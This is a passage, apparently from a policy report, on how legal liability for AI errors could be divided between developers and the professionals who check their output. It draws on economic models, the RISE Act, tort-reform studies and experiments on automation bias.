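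Many other policies do not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Explicit exclusions will cause disputes too. The standard form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A tool that writes a report on a scan seems to fit this definition, but it is less clear whether one that only highlights a suspicious area does. If the doctor was also careless, the hospital and its insurer could disagree about whether the injury arose from the AI.

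A hospital normally insures against malpractice under a separate policy, so the standard exclusion may not affect a claim over a missed tumour. The exclusion is a greater threat to an ordinary business whose chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice. Fenwick compares this to cyber risk, which insurers first excluded from general policies and later covered separately. Until insurers sell separate cover for AI, more deployers may be unable to pay their share.

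### Losses larger than anyone's assets

Joint liability adds little when a loss exceeds what every defendant can pay. Suppose an AI agent causes $1 trillion in damage. The developer has 30% of the fault and $50 billion in assets, while the deployer has 70% of the fault and $5 billion in assets. Under several liability, the developer owes $300 billion and the deployer owes $700 billion, but victims collect only the $55 billion the companies have. Under joint and several liability, each company owes the full $1 trillion, and victims still collect $55 billion.

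Joint liability raises the total compensation only if some company has more money than its own share of the damages. If the developer had $400 billion in assets, for example, it would pay $400 billion instead of its $300 billion share, and most of the loss would still be uncompensated. Bringing in chip suppliers, cloud companies and investors would add their assets, but the number of rich companies connected with any one system is limited. In a catastrophe bad enough to stop the courts from working, or to leave nobody alive to sue, neither rule would produce any compensation.

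The effect on care is just as limited. The developer with $50 billion saves nothing by taking a precaution that cuts the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion, because it goes bankrupt either way. A precaution that cuts the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1% is worth $10 billion to society but only $500 million to the developer, whichever rule the court uses to divide the loss.

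## Models in which one party builds the AI and another checks it

The developer's care and the hospital's care also affect each other. Doctors have less reason to look closely when the tool is more accurate, and the developer has less reason to prevent errors if doctors catch most of them. Economists have recently modelled this interaction to find out whether one party should bear the whole loss, which would spare courts from setting percentages. Making one party bear it all can also lead both to take care, provided that the price of the tool passes the cost of accidents from one to the other.

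The two main models treat the hospital and its doctor as a single user. In both, the danger is that AI wrongly encourages someone to take a risky step, so they are of little use for analysing a missed tumour. The examples here therefore use the opposite error, in which the tool reports a tumour that isn't there and the hospital may operate on a healthy patient.

### How much effort the doctor makes

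In the model by Obidzinski and Oytana, a developer without competitors chooses the tool's price and its accuracy, q, which is the probability that its report is right. If the tool reports no tumour, the hospital does not operate. If it reports one, the doctor decides how hard to study the case.

Operating on a healthy patient causes a loss of c. Only a fraction v of patients with a real tumour would benefit from surgery. The doctor's effort, e, is the probability of finding out whether this patient would benefit. If the doctor finds that the patient would not, for example because of frailty, the hospital cancels the operation.

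The doctor in this model does not read the scan again. Effort prevents harm indirectly, when a patient who is in fact healthy would also have been too frail to gain from surgery. The hospital bears a share α of any loss and the developer bears the rest. The hospital chooses the level of effort at which

α(1 − q̃)(1 − v)c = c′(e)

The left side is what the hospital expects to save by trying slightly harder, and the right side is what the extra effort costs. Here q̃ is the accuracy the hospital believes the tool has, which may be higher than q. The loss c is a fixed sum, while c′(e) is the slope of a separate function for the cost of effort.

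Suppose that v is 0.5, c is $100, q is 0.9 and effort costs 5e² dollars, so its marginal cost, c′(e), is 10e. For a fully liable hospital that judges the tool correctly, each unit of effort saves an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × $100, or $5, so it chooses an effort of 0.5. If it believes the tool is 95% accurate, it underestimates the risk by half and chooses an effort of 0.25. If it also bears only half the loss, its effort falls to 0.125.

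| Hospital's share | Accuracy the hospital believes | Effort | Expected harm | Harm plus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% (correct) | 0.5 | $7.50 | $8.75 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.25 | $8.75 | $9.06 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.125 | $9.38 | $9.45 |

If the tool's accuracy is fixed, giving the developer part of the liability only makes the doctor less careful. Any argument for sharing liability therefore has to depend on how it affects the level of accuracy the developer chooses.

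### How the price makes the developer pay

Obidzinski and Oytana find that, without bias, the best rule puts the whole loss on the user. The developer still has a reason to care about accuracy, even though nobody can sue it, because it has to sell the tool to someone who can be sued.

If the developer raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, the hospital's expected liability after each positive report falls from $7.50 to $6.75, assuming the hospital makes the same effort. The hospital will pay up to 75 cents more for that improvement. A developer without competitors can charge the full 75 cents, so it will improve the accuracy whenever doing so costs less than that. The developer gains as much from preventing harm as society does, and the hospital keeps its full incentive to make an effort.

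Moving part of the loss to the developer would reduce the doctor's effort and give the developer a new reason to limit the tool's accuracy. A more accurate tool leads the doctor to check less carefully, which makes any remaining error more likely to cause harm, and the developer would now pay for part of that harm.

The model therefore avoids the dilution of care that fixed shares cause, because the hospital pays the developer for accuracy through the price.

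### What overconfidence changes

A hospital that overestimates the tool puts too little effort into checking it, whatever the hospital's share of the loss. The effect of this overestimate on the developer is less obvious, because it depends on how the hospital perceives improvements to the tool.

Suppose the developer raises true accuracy from 90% to 92%. If the hospital believes accuracy rose from 93% to 97%, it will overpay for the improvement, and the developer will spend too much on accuracy. If the hospital believes it rose only from 95% to 96%, it will underpay, and the developer will spend too little.

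Sharing liability has the clearest effect when the developer overspends on accuracy. Giving the developer a share of the liability leads it to reduce accuracy, which cuts wasteful spending and can make the doctor more alert. But the doctor then bears less of the loss, which weakens the incentive to be alert. In the example, a hospital that bears half the loss tries harder than a fully liable one only if its estimate of the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to below 90%, a large loss of confidence that would presumably reflect a large loss of quality.

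Underspending seems the likelier problem with good tools. A hospital that believes a 90% accurate tool is 95% accurate sees room for at most five more points of improvement when there are actually ten, so on average it must undervalue those gains. Obidzinski and Oytana find that developer liability could raise or lower accuracy in this case. Liability gives the developer more to lose from errors, but it also makes the developer pay when a better tool makes the doctor complacent.

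The bias can matter more as tools improve. If a tool is 99% accurate and the doctor thinks it is 99.9% accurate, the doctor perceives only a tenth of the real risk. With the same costs as before, a fully liable hospital would choose an effort of 0.005 instead of 0.05. Obidzinski and Oytana find that the doctor's effort matters more in choosing a sharing rule when the bias is large relative to the tool's true error rate.

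Overconfidence can therefore justify giving the developer a share of liability, but it does not always do so. The right share depends on how wrong users are about the tool and whether they notice improvements to it, and both vary from tool to tool. Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledge that this makes a precise rule hard to design. They also analyze users who trust an algorithm too little. Under full liability, these users make too much effort, and the case for sharing is again uncertain.

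### When buyers cannot see the developer's work

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that everyone knows how reliable the technology generally is, but only the developer knows how much it has spent on improving its own product. Buyers therefore don't notice when a product is more accurate, so its price can't reward the developer for accuracy. The assumption is plausible for AI, since companies keep much of their training data and design secret.

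In their model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one that might harm a client. The AI's advice is always correct when the AI is reliable and correct half the time when it hallucinates, so an AI that is reliable 80% of the time gives correct advice 90% of the time. The expert can pay to check the AI's answer, which catches a certain fraction of hallucinations. The effort in Obidzinski and Oytana's model is not a check of the AI's answer.

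If the expert is liable, it checks exactly when checking is worth the cost, because it pays for all the harm that checking could prevent. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. Buyers expect this, and reliability stays at the general level of the technology.

If the developer is liable, each hallucination it prevents saves it money, so it invests in prevention. It still invests less than is ideal, because it ignores part of the benefit to the expert. The expert who follows the AI's advice now risks only a damaged reputation and may stop checking that advice.

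De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a risky option that is dangerous 30% of the time. It brings a benefit of 4, but when it goes wrong the client loses 20 and the expert suffers a reputational loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The table shows what these values imply at three levels of technology. Net value is the total benefit minus harm, reputational damage, checking costs and the developer's investment.

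| General reliability of the technology | Who is liable | Reliability of this AI | Does the expert check? | Chance of harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Expert | 40% | Yes | 1.8% | 0.81 |
| 40% | Developer | 55% | No | 6.7% | 0.60 |
| 80% | Expert | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Expert | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

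When the technology is 40% reliable, expert liability is the better rule because checking is valuable enough. At about 65%, developer liability becomes the better rule. Once reliability reaches about 89%, the expert would not check under either rule, so developer liability improves accuracy without reducing oversight. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves.

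In the middle of the table, at 80% reliability, developer liability produces more net value than expert liability but harms clients nearly three times as often. Net value is higher because experts save the cost of checking and go through with useful procedures that a check would have led them to cancel. Some hallucinated advice is right by luck. A legislator who cares more about preventing injuries than about total value would therefore keep the expert liable for longer, in this example until the technology is about 89% reliable.

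Better technology can also make clients less safe. If the expert is liable, raising the technology's reliability from 80% to 90% increases the chance of harm from 0.6% to 1.5%, because the expert stops checking. This is efficient in the model because checking now costs more than it saves, but the additional people harmed would not see it as efficient.

These results apply to dangerous activities. When an activity is safe enough to be worth doing even without AI advice, De Chiara and colleagues find that the expert behaves the same way under either rule. In that case, developer liability is always better because only it encourages investment.

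In these models, the loss can also be split between the developer who builds the AI and the expert who checks it. Raising the expert's share improves checking but reduces the developer's investment, so an intermediate share gives some of each benefit. The best share depends on whether checking or investment matters more.

### Better checkers and less accurate AI

Experts may keep checking the AI when the developer is liable if a serious mistake would badly damage their own reputation. De Chiara and colleagues find that, in that case, better checking can make the AI less accurate.

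If experts check the AI's output to protect their reputations, the developer gains less from making the AI more reliable. With the same figures for danger and harm, one more percentage point of reliability saves the developer 0.03 in expected damages when nobody checks, 0.006 when checkers catch 80% of hallucinations, and 0.003 when they catch 90%. The developer may decide it is cheaper to leave more errors for humans to catch than to build an AI that needs no checking.

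Some of that reduction is sensible, because preventing errors at great expense is wasteful if someone can easily catch them. But the developer counts only its own damages and investment, not the experts' time or the useful procedures they cancel, so it can reduce accuracy too far. If a hospital trains its doctors to check AI better, developers could therefore respond by supplying it with less accurate AI.

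A stronger concern for reputation can have a similar effect. If experts refuse to use an AI below a certain reliability, and reaching that level would be unprofitable, the developer may give up on improving the product.

Making the developer liable can also make experts too cautious. De Chiara and colleagues identify conditions under which experts check too much or take too few worthwhile risks. An expert who knows they won't check, and who fears for their reputation, may avoid the AI and choose the safe option.

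### Making the developer liable only if the user checked

A legislator might hope to get both benefits by making the developer liable if the expert checked the AI, and the expert liable if not. This rule resembles the due diligence defence in securities law, which protects a director who investigated properly.

This rule increases checking too much, because a check that costs 0.2 can free the expert from a possible liability of 20. With the values in the table, the expert would keep checking until the AI was about 95% reliable, even though checks stop being worthwhile at 89%.

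Some of these checks could be worthless. If a court can confirm that the expert checked but not what the expert found, an expert with little reputation at stake may discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway, because checking has already moved the liability to the developer. A hospital could avoid lawsuits under such a rule by having doctors click a box marked "reviewed", though this would not protect patients.

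The developer's incentive to invest also depends on whether the expert checks. Under the conditional rule, when AI is so reliable that experts stop checking, the developer is no longer liable and stops investing, so ordinary developer liability works better. At intermediate levels of reliability, however, De Chiara and colleagues find that the conditional rule can leave little reason to make the expert solely liable. Sole expert liability can still be best if reputation matters little and courts cannot tell what the check found.

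Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a related rule, manufacturer residual liability, in *Liability for robots II*. A negligent user or victim pays for the accident. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if the product had no defect. The rule covers robots that a human can still control, at least by maintaining them or responding to their warnings.

In this model, the manufacturer expects users to meet the standard of care, so it expects to pay for the accidents that remain. It invests in research until another dollar would save less than a dollar in damages. Buyers don't have to recognise a safe robot for this to work, because the price includes the cost of accidents, which makes safer robots cheaper. The rule would also compensate a patient harmed despite everyone's care, who gets nothing under ordinary negligence law.

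One weakness is that users who take due care pay no damages, so they may use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could record how much each customer uses the robot and charge for that use, for example per operation. The manufacturer would also have good reason to design the robot to keep records that could prove a user's negligence. Parisi, in *Liability or no liability?*, later considered the broader idea of placing residual losses on third parties.

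The results depend on courts recognising when a user was careless, which is difficult when the carelessness consists of not thinking. If courts do recognise a user's carelessness, the developer's incentive disappears. In the original scan example, the hospital and the patient were both at fault. Under the version of the rule that divides the loss between a negligent user and a negligent victim, the hospital would pay about $857,000 and the patient would bear about $143,000. The developer, despite having 30% of the fault, would owe nothing unless ordinary product liability law also applied.

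A developer under this rule therefore benefits when human oversight fails and the developer can prove it. Its records might make doctors more careful, as Guerra and colleagues expect. But it has little reason to redesign a screen that encourages doctors to accept results without checking them, because it avoids having to pay when it can show they were careless.

### Users who cannot pay or who differ

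Making the user fully liable achieves little if the user has no money. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, analysed this problem for products such as guns and lawnmowers. Their case for full user liability requires that users can pay for the harm and see how safe a product is. Such users take care, demand safe products and buy the right quantity. De Chiara and colleagues also find full user liability best when buyers can observe the AI's accuracy, so much of the disagreement between the two models comes from whether buyers can observe it.

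Hay and Spier propose that when users can't pay damages in full, the manufacturer should pay the rest. This gives the manufacturer a reason to make the product safe, although users still take too little care. Unlike the rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, Hay and Spier's rule does not depend on whether anyone was negligent.

The solution can fail badly when users differ. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 value the product at $12.99 and cause no harm, while one values it at $310.01 and causes $300 of harm. None of the buyers can pay damages. If the manufacturer isn't liable, it charges $10 and everyone buys, for a total gain of about $296 after subtracting the harm.

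If the manufacturer must cover the harm, the average cost rises to $13. The 99 harmless buyers refuse to pay that, leaving only the harmful one, and the price climbs to $310. The total gain falls to one cent. Similarly, careful clinics could have to pay for the accidents of careless ones and decide to do without a useful AI tool.

The example counts only total gains, not who receives them. When the manufacturer isn't liable, the victim bears the whole $300, while the buyers get the low price. An AI developer may be able to avoid the problem by monitoring how customers use its system and charging a careless clinic more, which a company that sells guns or lawnmowers usually can't do.

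Hay and Spier left open how far liability should extend when several suppliers contribute to one harm. They mention the Oklahoma City bombing, in which the bomber combined fertiliser and fuel in a rented truck. The two models of AI liability also include only one developer each, so they cannot be used to work out how to divide a loss among the companies that supplied the AI model, the training data and the finished tool.

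### Other assumptions that affect the results

Both models of AI liability assume that the developer can pay. If it can't, developer liability has less effect on accuracy, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary.

Both models also give the developer a monopoly. This matters less than it might seem when customers are unbiased, because competition also rewards observable safety in Hay and Spier's model. It matters more when customers are biased, because a monopolist has no reason to tell them that they overrate its product, but a competitor might. According to Obidzinski and Oytana, Miceli and Segerson found that the producer should bear all the liability if buyers in a competitive market misjudge the risk. De Chiara and colleagues leave open whether competition would encourage investment in accuracy.

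Obidzinski and Oytana's model assumes a fixed decision rule, which is harder to accept in medicine. In the model, the hospital never operates when the tool finds no tumour, so the doctor makes no effort in those cases. A real doctor can disagree with a negative result, and catching missed tumours is a large part of the job. Full hospital liability might also encourage doctors to check negative results, but this does not follow from the model.

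The expert in De Chiara and colleagues' model can overrule the AI, but must then pay for any harm, even if the developer would otherwise be liable. Developer liability therefore gives the expert a financial reason to follow the AI. In the model, the safe option never hurts anyone, but in medicine, leaving a tumour untreated can be fatal. If the same rule protected a doctor who followed an AI's negative reading, it could discourage the independent judgment the hospital needs most.

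The models also treat the hospital and the doctor as one user, and so assume that whoever pays the damages controls the effort. But a fully liable hospital may want its doctors to be careful and still give them 30 seconds per scan, because it cannot see how closely they look.

Contracts could change either model's result. De Chiara and colleagues point to Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI generated. A developer that accepts its customers' liability has a reason to invest, so customers have reason to believe that it will. Similar promises about medical errors could make developers liable without a change in the law, although few vendors guarantee even that their AI will perform as documented.

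De Chiara and colleagues mention several other recent models that study different choices. In Chen and Hua's model, a company decides how much to invest in safety and how much control to leave to users. Dai and Singh examine how liability and insurance payments affect whether doctors use AI. Llanes and Madio consider transparency rules when users misjudge the risks.

### The RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025, would adopt close to full user liability for licensed professionals. The bill would protect an AI developer from civil liability for errors that occur when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its product to serve a client.

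The developer would have to meet several conditions:

- Before release, it must publish a model card, a document that describes the product's training data, performance, intended uses and limitations.
- It must publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. It may withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explains why in writing.
- It must clearly tell professionals about known limitations, the ways the product can fail and the tasks it suits.
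- It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. Missing the deadline costs it protection only for later harm that the delay causes.

The protection does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It would override state claims against a protected developer, except those for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025), in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, stressed that professionals would keep their duty to verify AI outputs and denied that the bill created "blanket immunity".

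The models offer some support for this design. User liability works best when buyers can see how accurate a product is, and the publication rules could help them see it. But buyers would still rely largely on the developer's own tests. A model card also wouldn't help a busy doctor who doesn't read it, or who reads it and still trusts the tool too much.

The bill defines an error to include false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Even a developer that neglected worthwhile tests could therefore keep its protection if it published the required information and was not reckless. Whether it ran those tests would depend on whether customers noticed the difference and would pay for it.

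The bill also doesn't settle who bears the developer's share. In the original scan example, the patient could lose $300,000 in a state with several liability if the jury still assigned the developer 30% of the fault. With joint and several liability, the hospital would owe the patient $900,000 and probably could not recover anything from the developer.

The bill might protect human oversight by defining a professional as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. Read strictly, this could exclude a doctor who accepts every result after a glance, and the developer would then lose its immunity. That would give developers a reason to care whether hospitals gave doctors enough time to review results. A court might instead decide that any licensed doctor qualifies. The bill's emphasis on professional duties partly supports either reading.

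On 3 August 2026, eight months after the RISE Act was supposed to take effect, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced. The tracker gave the same status to the Right to Override Act, which would protect health workers who overrule AI and report problems. That bill addresses a gap in the RISE Act, since making doctors answer for AI errors does little good if their employers can punish them for disagreeing with the AI.

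More recent proposals in Congress would increase developers' responsibilities. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. These third parties include patients harmed by a doctor's use of AI, so the CLAIM Act and the RISE Act could have opposite effects on the same claim.

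## Evidence that liability rules change how carefully people act

Economic models assume that people take more care when they expect to pay more for carelessness. When American states limited joint and several liability, researchers could partly test this assumption by comparing injuries before and after the change. The federal securities reform of 1995 allowed another partial test. These reforms did not involve AI, but they changed how much a doctor or an auditor might owe for an error that someone else helped cause.

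### Births after states limited joint liability

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod 2006, final version 2008) studied American births from 1989 to 2001. During those years, some states began to allow a defendant to owe the whole loss only if it bore at least half the responsibility. The study used a tenth of the birth certificates from states that had changed their injury laws. It compared each county with itself over time, allowed each state its own trend, and adjusted for the mother's age, education and other characteristics.

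After a state limited joint liability, caesarean sections fell by about 7%. Complications that a careful doctor can often prevent, such as excessive bleeding, fell by about 13%. Complications that doctors can't prevent, such as a baby lying feet first, did not change, which suggests that doctors changed their behavior and weren't just seeing healthier patients. The reform had no detectable effect on Apgar scores, a quick rating of a newborn's condition.

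Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors took more care after the reform limited joint liability because it left more of the claim with them. Under joint liability, the hospital, which employs the nurses and is usually the richer defendant, might pay for the doctor's mistakes as well as its own. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, which only reduce the amount owed for errors, had the opposite effect, raising caesareans by about 5% and preventable complications by about 6%.

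Doctors responded even though they rarely pay damages themselves. Their insurance covers almost all claims, and insurers set premiums by specialty and area, not by the individual doctor's record. But a lawsuit takes up a doctor's time and causes worry, and any payment made on the doctor's behalf is recorded in a national data bank that hospitals can search. A radiologist whose hospital pays for every missed tumour might respond to liability for the same reasons. These reasons apply less to a recruiter who reviews AI scores, has no licence to lose, and appears in no such data bank.

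Some state courts struck down the new limits as unconstitutional, which allowed a further check. The old rule then applied to cases that had begun under the limits, so doctors who expected such a ruling had reason to change their behaviour before it came. Preventable complications rose in the 12 months before courts struck down limits on joint liability. They did not change in the year before new limits took effect, when doctors had no reason to act early. This pattern is hard to explain by general trends in medicine, but the liability explanation depends on doctors having followed constitutional litigation more closely than one might expect.

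The result for caesareans now looks doubtful. *Do tort reforms impact the incidence of birth by cesarean section?* (2017) re-examined the same period and traced such findings to an unstated assumption about births with no recorded method of delivery. The reforms had no significant effect among the 98.4% of births with a confirmed method. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2018), in *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform*, also question the reasoning behind the result. About 31% of malpractice claims in that period concerned a caesarean performed late or not at all, and only 3% concerned an unnecessary one. A doctor worried about being sued would therefore have had reason to operate more often.

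The finding on complications has more support. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of the research, counts six results in which the quality of obstetric care improved after limits on joint liability, three with no detectable effect and none in which it got worse. Some of the six come from the same study, so they are not all independent. One is from Iizuka, who used hospital discharge records from 1994 to 2007 and also found fewer preventable complications, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. The studies with no detectable effect measured outcomes such as infant mortality and birth weight, which depend on much besides the doctor's care at delivery.

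The review, which a hospital association funded, also describes a statistical problem in most of this literature. States changed their laws in different years, and the usual method partly compares states that reformed late with states that reformed early, whose outcomes may still be changing because of their own reforms. Few of the older studies correct for this.

### Accidental deaths

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) then looked beyond medicine in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, using every American death certificate from 1981 to 2004. They excluded car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits, leaving deaths from falls, drowning, suffocation, fires and similar accidents.

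These deaths fell by 2.8% to 3.4% after a state limited joint liability. If every state had done so, the estimates imply about 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year. The decline was about 6% among children up to age five and 4% to 5% among people 65 or over, with no clear change among working-age adults. Carvell and colleagues suggest that people such as landlords did more to prevent falls and other accidents at home, while employers already had stronger reasons to be careful, including workers' compensation and safety regulation.

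Several checks support the view that care really changed. Deaths outside hospitals fell at least as much as the total, so better emergency treatment is an unlikely cause. Car deaths and overdoses did not fall. Accidental deaths also did not fall in the two years before a reform, as they might have if safer states were more likely to pass one. The effect grew with time, from about 2% for reforms less than two years old to 4.6% for those older than five years.

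One would expect that growth if people learn about a law slowly. But when effects grow over time, the usual statistical method is least reliable and tends to understate a reform's impact. The study also allows each state its own trend, which makes the overall error harder to predict.

A more basic reason for caution is that Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect in 2007, using similar data. They counted overdoses and did not give each state its own trend. Carvell and colleagues had good reasons to exclude overdoses and include state trends, since overdoses were rising quickly and would hide a small change in other deaths. Still, an effect of about 3% that depends on these choices is less certain than one might expect from a study of millions of records. Carvell and colleagues also treat very different laws as one reform, including a Texas rule with a threshold of only 10%, although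 they found similar results when they counted only thresholds of 50% or more.

Nobody observed the precautions people took. Carvell and colleagues think that rich defendants gained a new reason to bring others into the case, because each percentage point of fault they could shift to someone else now reduced what they owed. Careless people whom victims had previously ignored could then expect to be brought into a case, and even those with no money might have to give evidence and appear in court.

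Under their theory, limiting joint liability doesn't always increase care. If a loss occurs only when two parties are both careless, splitting it weakens each party's incentive to be careful, while collecting everything from the richer party leaves the other with no incentive. If either party's carelessness alone is enough to cause the full $100 loss, then once one party has been careless, the other can't reduce the loss by being careful, so an even split charges the second party $50 too much.

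The original scan case is of the first kind, but the deaths in the study came from both kinds. A fall in overall accidental deaths is therefore weak evidence that several liability would improve care when a human check backs up an AI system.

### Auditors after the 1995 reform

Auditors' experience is closer to that of an AI overseer. When an auditor seriously doubts that a company can stay in business, it adds a "going-concern" warning to its report. If a company goes bankrupt without such a warning, investors have an obvious ground for suing the auditor. The 1995 Act reduced that risk by limiting most auditors' liability to a share of investors' losses unless they had known of the fraud.

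*Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) examined 694 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. Auditors were significantly less likely to have warned investors beforehand after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The drop was particularly large at the Big 6, the biggest accounting firms at the time. Those firms had the most money for investors to pursue under joint liability, so they had the most to gain when the Act limited it.

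The fall is more striking because the Act also made the profession's own standard on going-concern reporting a legal requirement (Journal of Accountancy, 2001), which, if anything, should have encouraged warnings.

But fewer warnings need not mean worse audits. The sample contains only companies that failed, so an auditor who warned about every client would have a perfect record in it, even though false alarms can harm clients and damage the auditor's reputation. Some warnings may be missing because auditors became less inclined to warn just to be safe. *There's No Place Like Home* notes that warnings come before only about half of all bankruptcies, and that nobody has established what the right proportion is.

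The study also can't isolate the effect of the rule on dividing losses. The 1995 Act applied to the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare, and the economy changed between the early and late 1990s. The Act also made securities fraud suits harder to bring. Auditors could have become less cautious because they expected fewer lawsuits, even if each defendant had still owed the full loss.

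### Whether the results conflict

Limits on joint liability seem to have made doctors and landlords more careful and auditors less careful. The simplest explanation is that these limits exposed doctors to more liability and auditors to less.

| Setting | Usual rich defendant | Whose care the study reflects | Likely effect of reform on their liability | Change after reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births | Hospital | Mainly doctors | Increase | Fewer preventable complications |
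| Accidents | Often a large organisation | Anyone who could have prevented the death | Increase for some, decrease for others | Fewer deaths |
| Audits | Auditor | Auditor | Decrease | Fewer warnings before bankruptcy |

On this reading, all three results fit the principle that people take more care when they personally have more to lose. The accident study adds that the extra care taken by people who could previously rely on a rich defendant to pay can outweigh any reduction in that defendant's care.

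The effect of a liability rule may also depend on the parties' relationship. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint liability when one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can with its subcontractors, and proportionate liability when the parties act independently. An auditor's job is to check someone else's work, so cutting its liability removes a reason to do so. A landlord and the maker of a faulty handrail have much less influence over each other.

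For AI, the effect of moving from joint to several liability would depend on which party has more money. If a large developer sells to small clinics, the developer would be in the auditors' position and the clinics in the doctors'. The clinics would probably check more carefully, and the developer would have less reason to build a tool that is hard to misuse. If a rich hospital buys from a start-up, the same change would give the start-up more reason to be careful and the hospital less.

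The studies also measure different outcomes. The medical and accident studies found fewer complications and deaths, which is plainly good, but the fewer warnings in the audit study may not be a bad result. The medical and accident studies are therefore better evidence that a rule for dividing liability can improve safety than the audit study is that such a rule can reduce safety. Still, the audit study is the only one of the three about someone whose main task is catching other people's errors.

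### Watching a system that usually works

Obstetricians can respond to liability by changing deliberate choices, such as whether to speed up labour or stay with a patient. A person overseeing an AI system often just has to keep paying attention, which people have much less control over.

Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed into the sea near Jakarta in January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned and left one engine pushing harder than the other. The pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they could not recover from the dive.

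The pilots' trust in a system that normally worked fits the facts of the crash better than "vigilance decrement", which Htin uses the crash to illustrate. Vigilance decrement means that people get worse at noticing problems the longer they passively watch a machine, but this flight lasted only about four minutes. Psychologists call such trust automation complacency when it leads people to monitor too little, and automation bias when it leads them to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other information.

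The lives of the pilots in the crash depended on those instruments, so no award of damages could have given them a stronger reason to look. Htin also cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot instead of leaving by a clearly marked route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. If people neglect a check when they believe their own safety depends on it, making them pay for injuries to strangers is unlikely to be enough to make them check.

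Liability can still be useful in such cases because it can influence how airlines train their pilots. Htin argues that pilots who have never encountered the symptoms of uneven thrust in training often can't recover when the automation disengages. An airline decides how much of that training its pilots get, and it has time to consider the cost of a crash when making that decision.

### How often people accept wrong advice

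Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, uses experiments on AI advice to work out what the law should expect from employers. In one, Jussupow and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to make diagnoses from radiological images. Those without AI advice were right about 77% of the time, compared with about 90% for those given correct advice and about 55% for those given wrong advice.

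Some physicians erred by using the AI's answer as their own first impression. Novices who disagreed with the AI tended to doubt themselves and accept its answer without checking. More experienced physicians often did check, but many looked only for evidence about the AI's answer and never reconsidered their own. They often did not find, or even look for, the evidence that would have contradicted the AI.

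These figures allow a rough calculation of what the human check is worth. The table assumes that the tool's accuracy would not change how physicians respond to correct advice or to incorrect advice.

| The tool is right | Doctor with the tool is right | Doctor alone is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 76% | 77% |
| 80% | 83% | 77% |
| 95% | 88% | 77% |
| 99% | 90% | 77% |

The tool helps the doctor once it is right more than about 63% of the time, but above about 85% it would do better without the doctor. At 95%, the doctor corrects more than half of the tool's few errors but also rejects a tenth of its many correct answers, which makes the results worse overall. Real doctors would probably trust a better tool more, so they would reject fewer correct answers but miss more errors. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. Even so, it shows why a law that punishes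 doctors only for following bad advice could be harmful, since doctors might respond by rejecting good advice.

Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that participants who had watched a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human adviser, even when they had also seen the model outperform the human. Mayrhofer calls this algorithm aversion and treats it, like overreliance, as a danger employers have to manage.

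Task difficulty explains only part of the overreliance. Liel and Zalmanson (2022) gave people an easy task, choosing which of three items matched a fourth in length. Without advice, participants were right about 98% of the time. They followed wrong advice in about 27% of the tasks when it supposedly came from an AI, and in about 19% when it supposedly came from other people.

Participants followed the AI's wrong answer less often when a second AI gave the correct one, and also when they were told that the task was highly significant, for instance because it would improve the safety of self-driving vehicles. The message about significance is the closest either experiment comes to testing accountability. Its effect suggests that people try harder when they think an error matters, but telling someone that a task is important is different from threatening them with a lawsuit, which may also make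 them defensive.

The timing of the advice also seems to matter. The physicians in the first experiment were more likely to ignore wrong advice if they had already made their own assessment. Jussupow and colleagues also recommend training physicians to question both the AI's view and their own, but the experiment did not test such training.

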